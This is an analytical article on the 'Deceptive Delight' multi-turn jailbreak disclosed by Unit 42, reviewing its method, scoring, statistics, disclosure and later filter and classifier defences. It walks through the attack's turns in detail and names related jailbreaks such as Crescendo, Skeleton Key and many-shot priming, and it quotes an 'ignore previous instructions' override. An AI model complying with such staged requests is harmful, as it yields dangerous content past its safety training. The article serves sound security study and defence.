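# Deceptive Delight: the multi-turn jailbreak that Unit 42 disclosed in October 2024

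## What Unit 42 disclosed in October 2024

Deceptive Delight is a technique for getting AI chatbots to write harmful text that their developers trained them to refuse. The user asks for a story that joins an unsafe topic to harmless ones, then asks for more detail. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research and security consulting team, published the technique on 23 October 2024. The team reported that the technique worked within three exchanges in about 65% of 8,000 attempts against eight language models.

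The press reports of that week all draw on a single article, Unit 42's *Deceptive Delight*, on the Palo Alto Networks website. *Researchers Reveal ‘Deceptive Delight’ Method to Jailbreak AI Models* (Lakshmanan, 2024) quotes two Unit 42 researchers, Jay Chen and Royce Lu. Most of Unit 42's work is more conventional. It studies attackers, advises companies on their defences and helps them after a breach. Palo Alto Networks also uses the team's findings in its products.

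### Safety training, content filters and jailbreaks

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns to produce text from an enormous body of writing, some of which covers things that companies don't want their chatbots to explain. Developers therefore use safety training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. This training changes how the model answers but does not reliably remove what it has learned. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce the forbidden content anyway. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe the aim as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it will do.

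A content filter is a separate program that checks the user's message before it reaches the model and the model's answer before it reaches the user, and can block either one. Companies build filters for speed because a slow one would delay every conversation, and Unit 42 considers them much less capable than the models they protect. Unit 42 turned the filters off to test the models' own safety training, so the 65% figure is for models without one of their common defences.

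### Why a conversation is harder to police than a message

Early jailbreaks, such as the widely shared "Do Anything Now" prompts, were mostly single-turn attacks, in which the attacker puts everything into one message. (A turn is one message from the user together with the model's reply.) These messages often contain openly malicious text, and Russinovich and colleagues point out that an input filter can catch one once defenders have seen it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Multi-Turn Context Jailbreak Attack on Large Language Models From First Principles* that a model update can also make an old prompt useless.

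A multi-turn attack is spread over several messages, which removes most of the signs a filter looks for. Microsoft described this problem in April 2024, after its own researchers had found such an attack. The company's standard filter could not detect it because no single message was a threat and keywords alone revealed too little. The pattern was clear only when the messages were considered together. The model had the same difficulty, because each request followed naturally from what it had just written and asked for only a little more.

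When Microsoft gave its existing detectors the whole conversation instead of only the latest message, the attack became significantly less effective. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025), a paper on defending models against multi-turn attacks, reports that cruder defences such as keyword blacklists and simple refusals work poorly against these attacks and cause more false alarms for harmless users.

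Sun and colleagues use a simple formal model in which a language model's safety mechanism is a threshold, τ. Each message has a degree of toxicity, *V*, and the language model refuses when *V* is greater than τ. A blunt harmful request exceeds τ. In a conversation, the last message can fall below τ even though that message and the history together would score about as high as the blunt request. Sun and colleagues also suppose that τ is more lenient in conversation, because safety training includes few long, complicated exchanges, which are expensive to make. They call both points intuitions, and a real language model is unlikely to contain a single threshold like τ. The formal model still shows why checking each message separately can miss harm in the conversation as a whole.

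Testing also neglected multi-turn jailbreaks. In April 2024 Russinovich and colleagues complained that every current benchmark (a standard set of test questions) covered only single-turn ones. This is partly because nobody can write a whole multi-turn test in advance. The attacker's next message depends on the model's last answer, whereas anyone can send the same list of single messages to each new model.

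### Crescendo and the Context Fusion Attack

Unit 42 named two multi-turn attacks as forerunners. One was Crescendo, developed by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan at Microsoft. It opens with a harmless general question and escalates in small steps that build on the model's own replies, usually in fewer than ten turns. Its developers compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a large one. They later published the work at the academic conference USENIX Security 2025.

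In August 2024, Sun and colleagues at Xidian University and 360 AI Security Lab introduced the Context Fusion Attack. It first builds an innocent-looking context around a subject so that the final request doesn't have to state its aim openly.

ITPro's *This new AI jailbreaking technique lets hackers crack models* described Deceptive Delight alongside several other jailbreaks. Researchers at Brown University had got past ChatGPT's safeguards by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Microsoft had described Skeleton Key, in which the attacker asks a model to amend its own rules of behaviour. Anthropic had warned of "many-shot" jailbreaking, which primes a model with a large number of question-and-answer pairs that show it complying.

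In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker supplies the earlier exchanges ready-made. In multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo and Deceptive Delight, the model answers at every step, and the attacker builds each new request partly on those answers. The two methods are easy to confuse, and Lakshmanan uses the terms interchangeably.

### The technique in outline

Deceptive Delight needs at least two turns. In the first, the user asks for a narrative that logically connects some harmless topics with an unsafe one. Unit 42's example combines a reunion with loved ones, the birth of a child and the making of an improvised weapon. In the second turn, the user asks the model to elaborate on each topic, and the model often gives details about the unsafe one too. In an optional third turn, the user asks for more on the unsafe topic alone. In Unit 42's test, this often made the answers more harmful and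 more specific.

Deceptive Delight is less like Crescendo than their shared "multi-turn" label suggests. Crescendo leaves its target out of the opening messages and works towards it, while Deceptive Delight includes the unsafe topic in the first message and disguises it with cheerful ones. The usual account of multi-turn attacks, in which every message looks harmless and only the whole conversation does not, therefore fits Crescendo well but Deceptive Delight only in part. A filter applied only to the first message would have the unsafe topic in its input, though it might not flag it. Unit 42 thought the harmless material would tend to mislead filters too, but could not test this because it had switched the filters off.

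Unit 42 said that Deceptive Delight differed from earlier multi-turn attacks in being much simpler and reaching the same goal in significantly fewer turns. The claim about turns is plausible, since Deceptive Delight takes two or three and Microsoft gave "fewer than 10" for Crescendo. SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak method with 65% success rate developed by researchers* cites a report by the company Pillar Security in which successful real-world jailbreaks of all kinds took five interactions on average. But Unit 42 compared its technique only with direct requests. It published no trial of Crescendo or the Context Fusion Attack on the same eight models, so its results don't show whether Deceptive Delight is more or less effective than those attacks, or by how much.

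### The "attention span" explanation

Unit 42 also suggested why a model that refuses a direct request might comply when the same topic appears in a story. It argued that language models have a limited "attention span", meaning a limited capacity to process and retain context. In its account, when a passage mixes harmless and dangerous material, the model has trouble assessing all of it, focuses on the harmless parts and pays too little attention to the dangerous ones. Unit 42 compared this to a distracted person who skims a detailed report and misses a subtle warning.

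This explanation is a hypothesis that Unit 42 did not test. The experiment measured how often the technique worked, and a high success rate could have many causes. A test might keep the unsafe request fixed, make the surrounding text longer or more complex, and check whether models refused less often.

The article's closest thing to a test of the distraction theory is a side comparison in which Unit 42 varied the number of harmless topics. Success eventually fell as they added more, whereas a simple version of the theory predicts that it would keep rising. Unit 42 attributed the drop to answers that said less about the unsafe topic, so the comparison does little to refute or support the theory.

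Taken literally, the limited-capacity explanation is also hard to reconcile with many-shot jailbreaking, which depends on a model taking in hundreds of question-and-answer pairs and following their example. A short story about a family reunion is much shorter, so it is hard to see how a model could run out of room for it. It is more believable that the model processes the unsafe part but gives it too little weight. Unit 42 moved closer to this view in a later article, which argued that attackers can draw the attention mechanism, the component that lets a model focus on particular parts of its input, towards the benign parts.

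The later article also applies this account to Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues had already explained differently. They thought that models tend to follow patterns and attend closely to recent text, especially their own. On that view, the model gives too much weight to its last answer, whereas Unit 42 thinks it gives too little weight to the dangerous part of the request. Sun and colleagues emphasise the shortage of multi-turn examples in safety training, which could explain much of the attacks' success without any limit on attention. Unit 42's data do not distinguish between these explanations.

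Unit 42 wrote about models' attention span as though it were an established fact, and the trade press did the same. SecurityWeek's *‘Deceptive Delight’ Jailbreak Tricks Gen-AI by Embedding Unsafe Topics in Benign Narratives* quoted the explanation at length without comment. SC Media stated, without attribution, that models' limited contextual awareness makes them less likely to recognise unsafe content spread over several interactions.

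### How Unit 42 framed the finding

Unit 42 did not name the eight models it tested, explaining that it could not test every model and did not want to create a false impression of any AI provider. This makes some sense, because naming them would have singled out those products while untested rivals, possibly weaker ones, would have escaped scrutiny.

Unit 42 also cautioned that the technique "targets edge cases" and does not necessarily reflect typical use, and said it believed most AI models are safe and secure when people operate them responsibly and with caution. The point about edge cases is fair, since the researchers set out to make models fail. The reassurance about most models is only a belief, because the experiment included no ordinary users and could not have shown how models behave with them. Some of the coverage was less restrained. ITPro ran a headline about hackers cracking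 models "in just three interactions".

Unit 42 wrote that the findings are not evidence that AI is inherently insecure or unsafe, although language models will probably never be completely immune to jailbreaks. It argued that safety does not depend on the model alone, so companies should put several layers of defence around a model and expect that any one of them will sometimes fail.

Unit 42 gave several reasons for doubting that models can be made immune to jailbreaks. Language is complex and adaptable, which gives attackers endless ways to rephrase a request. Developers have to balance restrictions against usefulness, and current safety training methods have limits. Unit 42 also didn't expect progress in AI to solve the problem, since more advanced models are better at interpreting the nuanced prompts that attackers write. These arguments are sensible, but they concern language and training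 in general and don't depend on the results of Unit 42's tests.

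## How the test was run and what its numbers show

Unit 42 wrote 40 unsafe topics by hand in six categories: hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and "dangerous". For each topic it built five test cases, varying which harmless topics it added or how many. It ran every test case five times on each of the eight models, since a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently. That makes 40 × 5 × 5 × 8 = 8,000 attempts, or 1,000 for each model and 200 for each unsafe topic.

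### How Unit 42 scored the answers

Unit 42 thought this was too much for human raters, so it used a language model as a judge to give each answer two scores from 0 to 5. The harmfulness score runs from benign to extremely unsafe, and the quality score measures how relevant and detailed the answer is on the unsafe topic. An attempt counted as successful if both scores were at least 3. The quality score is a sensible addition because an answer can include a harmful sentence and still contain almost no useful information.

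Unit 42 acknowledged that the success rate depends on the threshold the tester chooses. It defended its threshold of 3 as the midpoint of the scale, which it thought would neither underestimate nor overestimate the result. But 3 is the midpoint only if the scale runs from 1 to 5, as the article's summary describes it; the midpoint of 0 to 5 is 2.5. Using the midpoint also doesn't guarantee an accurate rate, because accuracy depends on whether people would also call the answers that score 3 harmful.

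A chart in the article's appendix shows the success rate at each threshold from 1 to 5, where an attempt counts as a success only if its harmfulness and quality scores both reach the threshold. Raising the threshold can only remove successes, so only the size of the drop is informative. The rate is highest at thresholds 1 and 2 and much lower at 5. Many of the successes behind the 65% figure therefore fell short of the top score on one or both measures, so the figure is not the share of attempts that produced a complete set of dangerous instructions.

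Other studies set different thresholds for a successful jailbreak. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a small study of multi-turn attacks, required a 4 on a five-point scale, where a 3 meant general content that nobody could act on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) counted partial compliance, its level 3, as harmful. The same answer could be a jailbreak in one study and a failed attempt in another, which makes success rates from different papers hard to compare.

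### The results

When Unit 42 put the unsafe topics to the models directly, the success rate was 5.8%, which served as the baseline. With Deceptive Delight, it was 64.6%, about eleven times as high. Unit 42 also used the baseline to check that its topics were harmful enough to trigger refusals, so the baseline was low partly by design.

SC Media reported that the attack succeeded 48% of the time against the most resistant of the eight models and 80.6% of the time against the least resistant. Models that complied more often with direct requests also tended to do worse against Deceptive Delight.

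Success usually peaked at the third turn. Between the second turn and the third, the average harmfulness score rose by 21% and the average quality score by 33%. These are relative rises in a score, not in physical danger, so a 21% rise could mean going from 3.0 to about 3.6. A fourth turn brought no significant increase in either score, and the success rate declined. Unit 42's explanation is that by then the conversation contains so much unsafe text that the model's safety training is more likely to take effect. That is plausible, but Unit 42 did not test it.

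The decline means Unit 42 must have scored each turn separately in that comparison, because a running total of successful attempts could never fall. The article doesn't make clear whether the 64.6% covers only answers at the third turn or any answer up to that point. If it covers any answer, Deceptive Delight had more chances to succeed on each attempt than a direct request, which had only one.

The jailbreak tended to succeed most often on topics involving violence, and much less often on sexual content and hate. Unit 42 concluded that most models have stronger protection in those two areas. The pattern held across models, but this is limited confirmation because every model faced the same 40 topics, only about seven for each of the six categories. If Unit 42 happened to write blunter topics about hate than about violence, all eight models would show the same difference. Unit 42 warned that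 its choice of topics and the way the judge rated severity may have biased these results.

### How precise the 64.6% is

Unit 42 gave no margin of error, but it is possible to estimate one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formula for a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent attempts:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.646 and *n* = 8,000, the margin is about 1 percentage point.

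This is too optimistic, because the attempts are not independent. Miller recommends treating related questions as a cluster. Here each topic was used in 200 attempts, and a topic that gets past one model's safety training may well get past another's. In the extreme case, all 200 attempts on a topic would succeed or fail together, so Unit 42 would have only 40 independent observations. The margin would then be about 15 points, for a range of roughly 50% to 79%.

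The true margin is somewhere in between and depends on ρ, the correlation between two attempts on the same topic. The 1-point margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 199ρ), so a correlation of 0.1 gives a margin of about 5 points, and 0.3 gives about 8. Unit 42 didn't publish results for individual topics, so outsiders can't calculate the correlation.

Even in the extreme case, Deceptive Delight's success rate stays above the baseline. The lower end of its range is about 50%, while the baseline stays under 20% on the same pessimistic assumption. The difference between the most and least resistant models, almost 33 points, also exceeds its margin of error, which would be about 20 points.

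These margins account only for chance variation. Miller's method treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population, but Unit 42 wrote its own. It also did not pick the eight models at random. Their results varied so widely that 64.6% is a poor prediction for any other model.

### What the design leaves out

The most important omission is a single-message version of the attack. Unlike a direct request, Deceptive Delight asks for a story, adds harmless topics and spreads the request over several turns. Without a test of the same story request in one message, Unit 42's results cannot separate the effect of the story from the effect of the turns. A single message might have worked nearly as well, in which case the multiple turns would not be the reason for the attack's success. Later studies have compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks more directly.

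Unit 42 also never tested a story about the unsafe topic alone, so it is hard to tell how much the harmless topics contribute. Changing the number of harmless topics moved the success rate by only about eight percentage points, which Unit 42 called not significant, though it reported no statistical test. Asking for fiction could account for most of the attack's success.

With the content filters off, the test also gives no way of knowing how far they would lower the 64.6% in a finished product.

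Nobody can repeat the experiment exactly, because Unit 42 didn't name the models it tested. Names would have helped, though less for proprietary models, which companies can change at any time. In *JailbreakBench*, a standard set of jailbreak tests, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) found that one attack's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% after they released the prompts. They thought safety patches were the likely reason.

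### Whether the judge model was right

All of these results depend on the judge's scores. Unit 42 reported no comparison between those scores and human ratings of the same answers, but it cited two papers in support of using a language model as the judge.

*JailbreakBench* found that Llama-3-70B, used as a judge, agreed with human experts 90.7% of the time on a set of 300 prompts and answers. Of these, 200 came from jailbreaks and 100 were harmless exchanges that resembled harmful ones. Chao and colleagues made the jailbreaks with three automated methods, none of which spreads a story over several turns. The result shows that a judge model can do well, but it doesn't measure how well Unit 42's judge did on Unit 42's stories.

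The other paper was apparently *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), which compared models with human raters on 20 datasets. Unit 42 wrote that the model it selected had the highest correlation with human judges, which suggests OpenAI's GPT-4o, because it ranked first in several of the comparisons. But most of those datasets concern other tasks, such as translation and summaries. Toxicity and safety were among the properties on which the models' ratings agreed least with people's, and on one collection of safety ratings GPT-4o's agreement was worse than chance. A good average on other tasks is therefore weak support for using a model to grade jailbreaks.

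A judge raises the success rate when it counts a harmless answer as harmful (a false positive) and lowers it when it misses a harmful answer (a false negative).

Schwinn and colleagues checked automated judges against 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did little better than chance. The attack that looked strongest in one comparison became the weakest once they corrected for false positives. That attack generates many answers and keeps the one the judge rates most harmful, so it favors answers that the judge mistakes for harmful. Unit 42 averaged its five repeats instead of keeping the best, which avoids this problem. Schwinn and colleagues also gave their human raters only answers that another automated judge had already flagged. These are harder to judge than a typical batch, which contains many plain refusals.

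A storytelling style, however, can make judges miss harmful answers. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers from the *JailbreakBench* judge dataset as stories. Human annotators gave the rewritten answers the same labels as before, but three of the four judges missed more of the harmful ones. One judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, and another's from 50% to 70%. The fourth judge's miss rate barely changed.

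*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 answers labelled by humans. One judge, a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers, caught 97% of them but also flagged a fair number of harmless ones. The other three were general chat models instructed to act as judges, which is closer to what Unit 42 used. They caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Gao then took harmful answers that these three had caught and presented the same text as a line from a thriller, and they changed their verdict in 41% to 60% of cases. These were small open models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a stronger judge such as GPT-4o may well do better.

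*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) more recently compared an automated judge's verdicts with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones.

A simple correction shows how much these errors could matter:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

The table applies it to Unit 42's 64.6%, assuming Unit 42's judge made mistakes at the rates found in each study. The false positive rates for Gao's judges follow from the precision and recall Gao reports.

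| Source of the error rates | False positives | False negatives | 64.6% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, specialised classifier | 16% | 3% | 60% |
| Chao and colleagues, Llama-3-70B | 11.6% | 5.5% | 64% |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 2.3% | 23.6% | 84% |
| Gao, best of the chat models | 13% | 35% | almost 100% |

None of these is a good estimate of the true rate, because a judge's error rates change with the answers it grades. For example, a judge with a false positive rate of 11.6% would flag more than a tenth of the answers even if every model refused every time, but in Unit 42's own baseline, the judge flagged only 5.8% of the answers to direct requests. Plain refusals are easy to grade, and stories that mix harmless and harmful topics are probably harder.

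Unit 42's choice of 3 as the threshold for success adds to the uncertainty. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley had three leading models score every answer independently. All three agreed that the four successful jailbreaks were successes, but they differed in how often they gave a 3, the score for partial compliance. Such borderline answers could move Unit 42's success rate considerably, though *ADVERSA* covers only 15 conversations, too few to say by how much. *GuidedBench*, which reviewed 37 jailbreak studies, found that scoring without specific criteria for each question leads to misleading conclusions. Its question-by-question guidelines cut the disagreement between judges by at least 76%.

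The studies most similar to Deceptive Delight, which also place harmful content inside a story, suggest that the measured success rate of 64.6% is more likely too low than too high. They favor that conclusion only slightly, because they tested other judges and a threshold of 3 is fairly lenient. The finding that the attack succeeds more often than the baseline is much more secure. For the true success rate to be no higher than the baseline, the judge would have had to flag about 62% of the harmless answers by mistake. Human labels for a few hundred of Unit 42's answers would have resolved most of this uncertainty.

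### The comparison with real-world attacks

SC Media reported the 65% alongside a figure from Pillar Security's report, which found that about 20% of real-world jailbreak attempts succeed. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that Deceptive Delight is three times as effective as what attackers normally do.

Pillar's 20% figure, reported in *The State of Attacks on GenAI* (Sarig, 2024), comes from more than 2,000 live applications and counts attempts that got past the application's guardrails, whereas Unit 42 attacked models with their filters off. Pillar's figure includes clumsy attempts by whoever happened to be trying, using many methods, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions or forcefully repeating a demand. Unit 42's researchers ran one prepared technique 8,000 times. They were trying to get harmful text, while 90% of the successful attacks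 in Pillar's data leaked sensitive data. A fair comparison would require running both sets of attacks on the same systems, with the same definition of success.

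## How AI companies and security firms responded

No AI developer is known to have responded publicly to the disclosure. Unit 42 did not name the eight models it tested, so journalists had no particular company to ask, and the reports in SecurityWeek, SC Media and ITPro include no statement from a developer. A developer may have responded privately or changed a model without announcing it.

Unit 42 shared its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members use such intelligence to protect their customers. Unit 42's article does not mention telling the developers, who were best placed to retrain the models.

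Reporting the jailbreak to AI developers might not have been easy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (August 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Most of those routes were reward programmes that required researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, and received only an automated reply. Both writers work with people who look for jailbreaks, so they have an interest in better channels. Their account covers 2025 and 2026, so it doesn't establish what Unit 42 would have encountered in 2024.

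### Naming the affected products

The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) named the affected services, which Unit 42 had not done. The center, based at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected reports of software flaws and coordinated their repair since 1988. Its note covers two jailbreaks other than Deceptive Delight. One, "Inception", also relies on an imagined scenario, and the center listed eight services as vulnerable to it: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. It listed all of these except Meta AI for the second. The center told most of the developers on 6 March 2025, seven weeks before it published the note.

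The note has entries for seven companies, but only DeepSeek's contains a statement. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. Its entry is marked "Not Affected" for Inception, even though DeepSeek is on the center's own list of affected services. Microsoft has no entry, though Copilot is on the list. The center wrote that "various" companies had sent statements and altered their services, which is hard to reconcile with six entries that record no statement. Some companies may have replied on condition that the center not publish their statements.

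Even so, naming the tested models lets customers find out whether a product they use is affected, journalists ask its developer what has changed, and other researchers repeat the test. Nobody outside Unit 42 can do these things because it did not name the eight models it tested.

Unit 42 could have listed its eight models alphabetically without saying which score belonged to which model. This would have given outsiders most of the benefit of naming them. It would also have addressed the argument for anonymity, which is that readers would have used a small test to rank the models. The CERT Coordination Center avoided this problem by naming services without publishing success rates.

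### Later uses of the technique

In January 2025, three months after the disclosure, Unit 42 published *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, which named the developer of the model tested. The team tried Deceptive Delight, Crescendo and a third jailbreak on a distilled DeepSeek model (a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one). Deceptive Delight got the model to write two kinds of attack code, one for breaking into databases and one for running commands remotely on Windows computers. Unit 42 described the second as "semi-rudimentary".

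Unit 42 reported high bypass rates but published only examples, so readers can't compare DeepSeek with the eight earlier models. It also said it had no reason to think that DeepSeek's web-hosted versions would respond differently. That is weak support for a conclusion about those versions, because a hosted service can have filters that a downloaded model lacks. If naming companies risks giving a false impression, the risk was greater here because DeepSeek was the only company tested.

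Keysight, which makes test equipment, is the clearest case of a company acting on the disclosure itself. On 20 June 2025 it added Deceptive Delight to BreakingPoint, its product for testing security systems, so customers can check whether their defences detect or block the attack. In July, Keysight's *Camouflage & Distraction* reported that the company's researchers had replicated the attack and had also got a version to work against xAI's Grok with a single request. It gave one example and no success rate, so it doesn't supply the comparison between single-turn and multi-turn versions that Unit 42's test lacked.

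### Unit 42's advice and its commercial interest

Unit 42 advised companies that use language models to turn on content filters, keep testing and write tighter system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. It recommended that these prompts state which topics are allowed and give the model a clear role, such as nutrition consultant. It also suggested placing safety reminders before and after the user's text.

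Unit 42 published no test of these measures against Deceptive Delight. A narrow role makes sense for a nutrition chatbot, which rarely needs to write stories about weddings and weapons. It is less useful for a general chatbot, whose users often ask for fiction. Unit 42 also recommended filters as a robust second layer of defence, although it warned that this technique was likely to mislead them.

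Palo Alto Networks sells AI security products, and Unit 42's articles often promote them. The DeepSeek article recommended the company's products and its AI security assessment. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unit 42 investigation, and its page also advertises a service called Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense. The company stands to gain when readers conclude that a model's safety training is not enough, which is a reason to look for evidence behind its advice. Two later Unit 42 studies provide some.

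### How well content filters work

Unit 42's *Bad Likert Judge* describes a different multi-turn jailbreak, which exploits a model's ability to rate harmful text. The company tested it on six unnamed models, first without filters and then with every available filter at its strongest setting. Unit 42 reported that the filters reduced the jailbreak's success rate by an average of 89.2 percentage points.

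The 89.2% fall in the jailbreak's success rate with filters must be relative, which would take the average from about 68% to about 7%. It can't be a fall of 89 percentage points, because the average success rates on the six models without filters were 81%, 72%, 73%, 74%, 32% and 77%, with a mean of about 68%. Even the highest bar in Unit 42's chart of the filter results is 87.6%.

This is still a large reduction. In a separate check, the judge model agreed with Unit 42's own labels 85% of the time, so the remaining 7% is uncertain, but errors at that rate are unlikely to explain the whole drop. It is less clear whether the filters would work as well against Deceptive Delight, which surrounds the harmful text with an innocent story. Unit 42 didn't report how many harmless requests the filters blocked at their strongest setting.

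Unit 42 measured false alarms in a later study, *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, which compared the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms. The team finished testing before 10 March 2025. It put the same language model behind each platform's filters, chose the strictest settings and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks. To test the output filters, it turned off the input filters. The model itself refused 109 of the jailbreaks, which left 14 harmful answers for each output filter to catch.

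| Platform | Jailbreaks missed by input filter (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked by input filter (of 1,000) | Harmful answers missed by output filter (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 (47%) | 1 (0.1%) | 5 |
| 2 | 11 (9%) | 6 (0.6%) | 1 |
| 3 | 9 (7%) | 131 (13.1%) | 6 |

Unit 42 reports that Platform 1's filter missed 51 jailbreaks, but also that it blocked 65 of the 123, which leaves 58.

Platform 2 did much better than the other two overall. Platform 3 caught only two more jailbreaks at the input than Platform 2, but it also blocked more than a hundred more harmless prompts, 95 of them about mathematics. Companies can't assume that the strictest filter is the best or that filters work the same way on every platform.

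Role play accounted for 59 of the 71 misses that Unit 42 classified, and storytelling for two. Unit 42 did not report how many of the 123 jailbreaks used role play, so these counts don't show whether filters are worse at stopping jailbreaks built on a story. If most of the 123 used role play, most of the misses would too, even if the filters handled role play no worse than anything else.

All 123 jailbreaks were single-turn attacks from *JailbreakBench*, a public collection that the platforms' developers could have studied, so the results probably overstate how well the filters would handle a new multi-turn attack.

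### Developers' newer defences

Developers have since built filters that check more of the conversation. They built these in response to jailbreaks in general, and there is no sign that Unit 42's disclosure prompted them.

The best-documented example comes from Anthropic. Its first "constitutional classifiers" were filters trained on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. They checked the user's input and the model's output separately and, according to Anthropic, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Attackers could still get past them by making the output look harmless when read without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which judges each part of an answer in the context of the whole conversation.

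The researchers paid people to attack both systems and counted serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old system and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. But at the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced only about four, so the difference could easily be luck.

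Two later versions, which also read the whole exchange, strengthen the case. Together, the three systems had eight serious vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. The comparison is rough because the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some tests.

The final version refuses 0.05% of harmless queries and adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in 1,700 hours of attempts. Experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the previous version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

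These classifiers read the whole exchange, which is a sensible way to counter attacks that spread a request over several turns. But they are designed to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They don't cover most of Unit 42's categories, including hate, harassment and self-harm, or the improvised weapon in its best-known example. The results therefore don't show how a current Claude model would handle Deceptive Delight on those subjects.

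Anthropic treats classifiers as one layer among several, alongside safety training, access controls and monitoring of past use. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a reprint of a New York Times article from May 2026, includes Deceptive Delight in a list of jailbreaks. In the same article, Anthropic's spokesperson, Paruul Maheshwary, defends Claude's layered protections in general, saying, "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others."

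Anthropic's view depends on the same disguise not getting past several layers at once. Unit 42's comparison of the three platforms allows a rough check. The model failed to refuse 14 of the 123 jailbreaks. If the input filters and the model failed independently, about seven of those 14 should also have passed Platform 1's input filter, and about one each should have passed the filters on Platforms 2 and 3. The actual numbers were five, none and none. In this small sample, the jailbreaks that got past the model were no more likely than the others to get past the filter, which supports Anthropic's view. The result might differ for a multi-turn story.

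A report about a named product drew a much faster response in June 2026. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

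By 30 June, when the government lifted the order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting similar jailbreaks. The order probably mattered more than naming the model, but no government could have issued such an order about an anonymous model.

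Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it suspected no developer could currently make its models perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Unit 42 had reached much the same conclusion in 2024. If some jailbreaks will always succeed, developers need a way to decide which ones matter most. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale is based on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find.

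A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets the lowest rating on this scale, however often it works. Deceptive Delight would score high on ease of discovery because Unit 42 published it. The code it produced in the DeepSeek test would probably score low on what attackers gain, because Unit 42 called part of that code rudimentary.

Most of these layers protect only models that a company runs on its own computers. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without filters or monitoring, and The New York Times reported that a tool called Heretic can remove the safety training with very little effort. Unit 42 tested eight models with the filters off, including open ones, and for someone running an open model at home, those conditions were close to real use.

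## What later research shows about robustness over several turns

Unit 42's test did not show whether Deceptive Delight works because of its story or because of its several turns. The team soon gathered evidence on this question, though for other attacks. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* covers 17 chatbots and similar products, with results as of 10 November 2024. The researchers entered their prompts through the products' own websites, so the prompts were subject to whatever protections each company had added. They checked the answers by hand.

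Unit 42 tried six single-turn methods and two multi-turn ones, Crescendo and Bad Likert Judge. On the five goals that involved harmful content, such as malware and hate speech, the multi-turn methods together succeeded 39.5% to 54.6% of the time, depending on the goal, compared with 20.7% to 28.3% for the single-turn methods together. Unit 42 concluded that multi-turn methods are generally more effective at producing harmful content.

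That conclusion depends on averaging strong single-turn methods with very weak ones, as the rates for individual methods show.

| Method | Turns | Success rate on harmful-content goals |
|---|---|---|
| Storytelling | One | 52.1% to 73.9% |
| Role play | One | 48.5% to 69.9% |
| Bad Likert Judge | Several | 45.9% on average |
| Crescendo | Several | 43.2% on average |
| "Do Anything Now" | One | 7.5% to 9.2% |
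| Repeated token | One | 0% |

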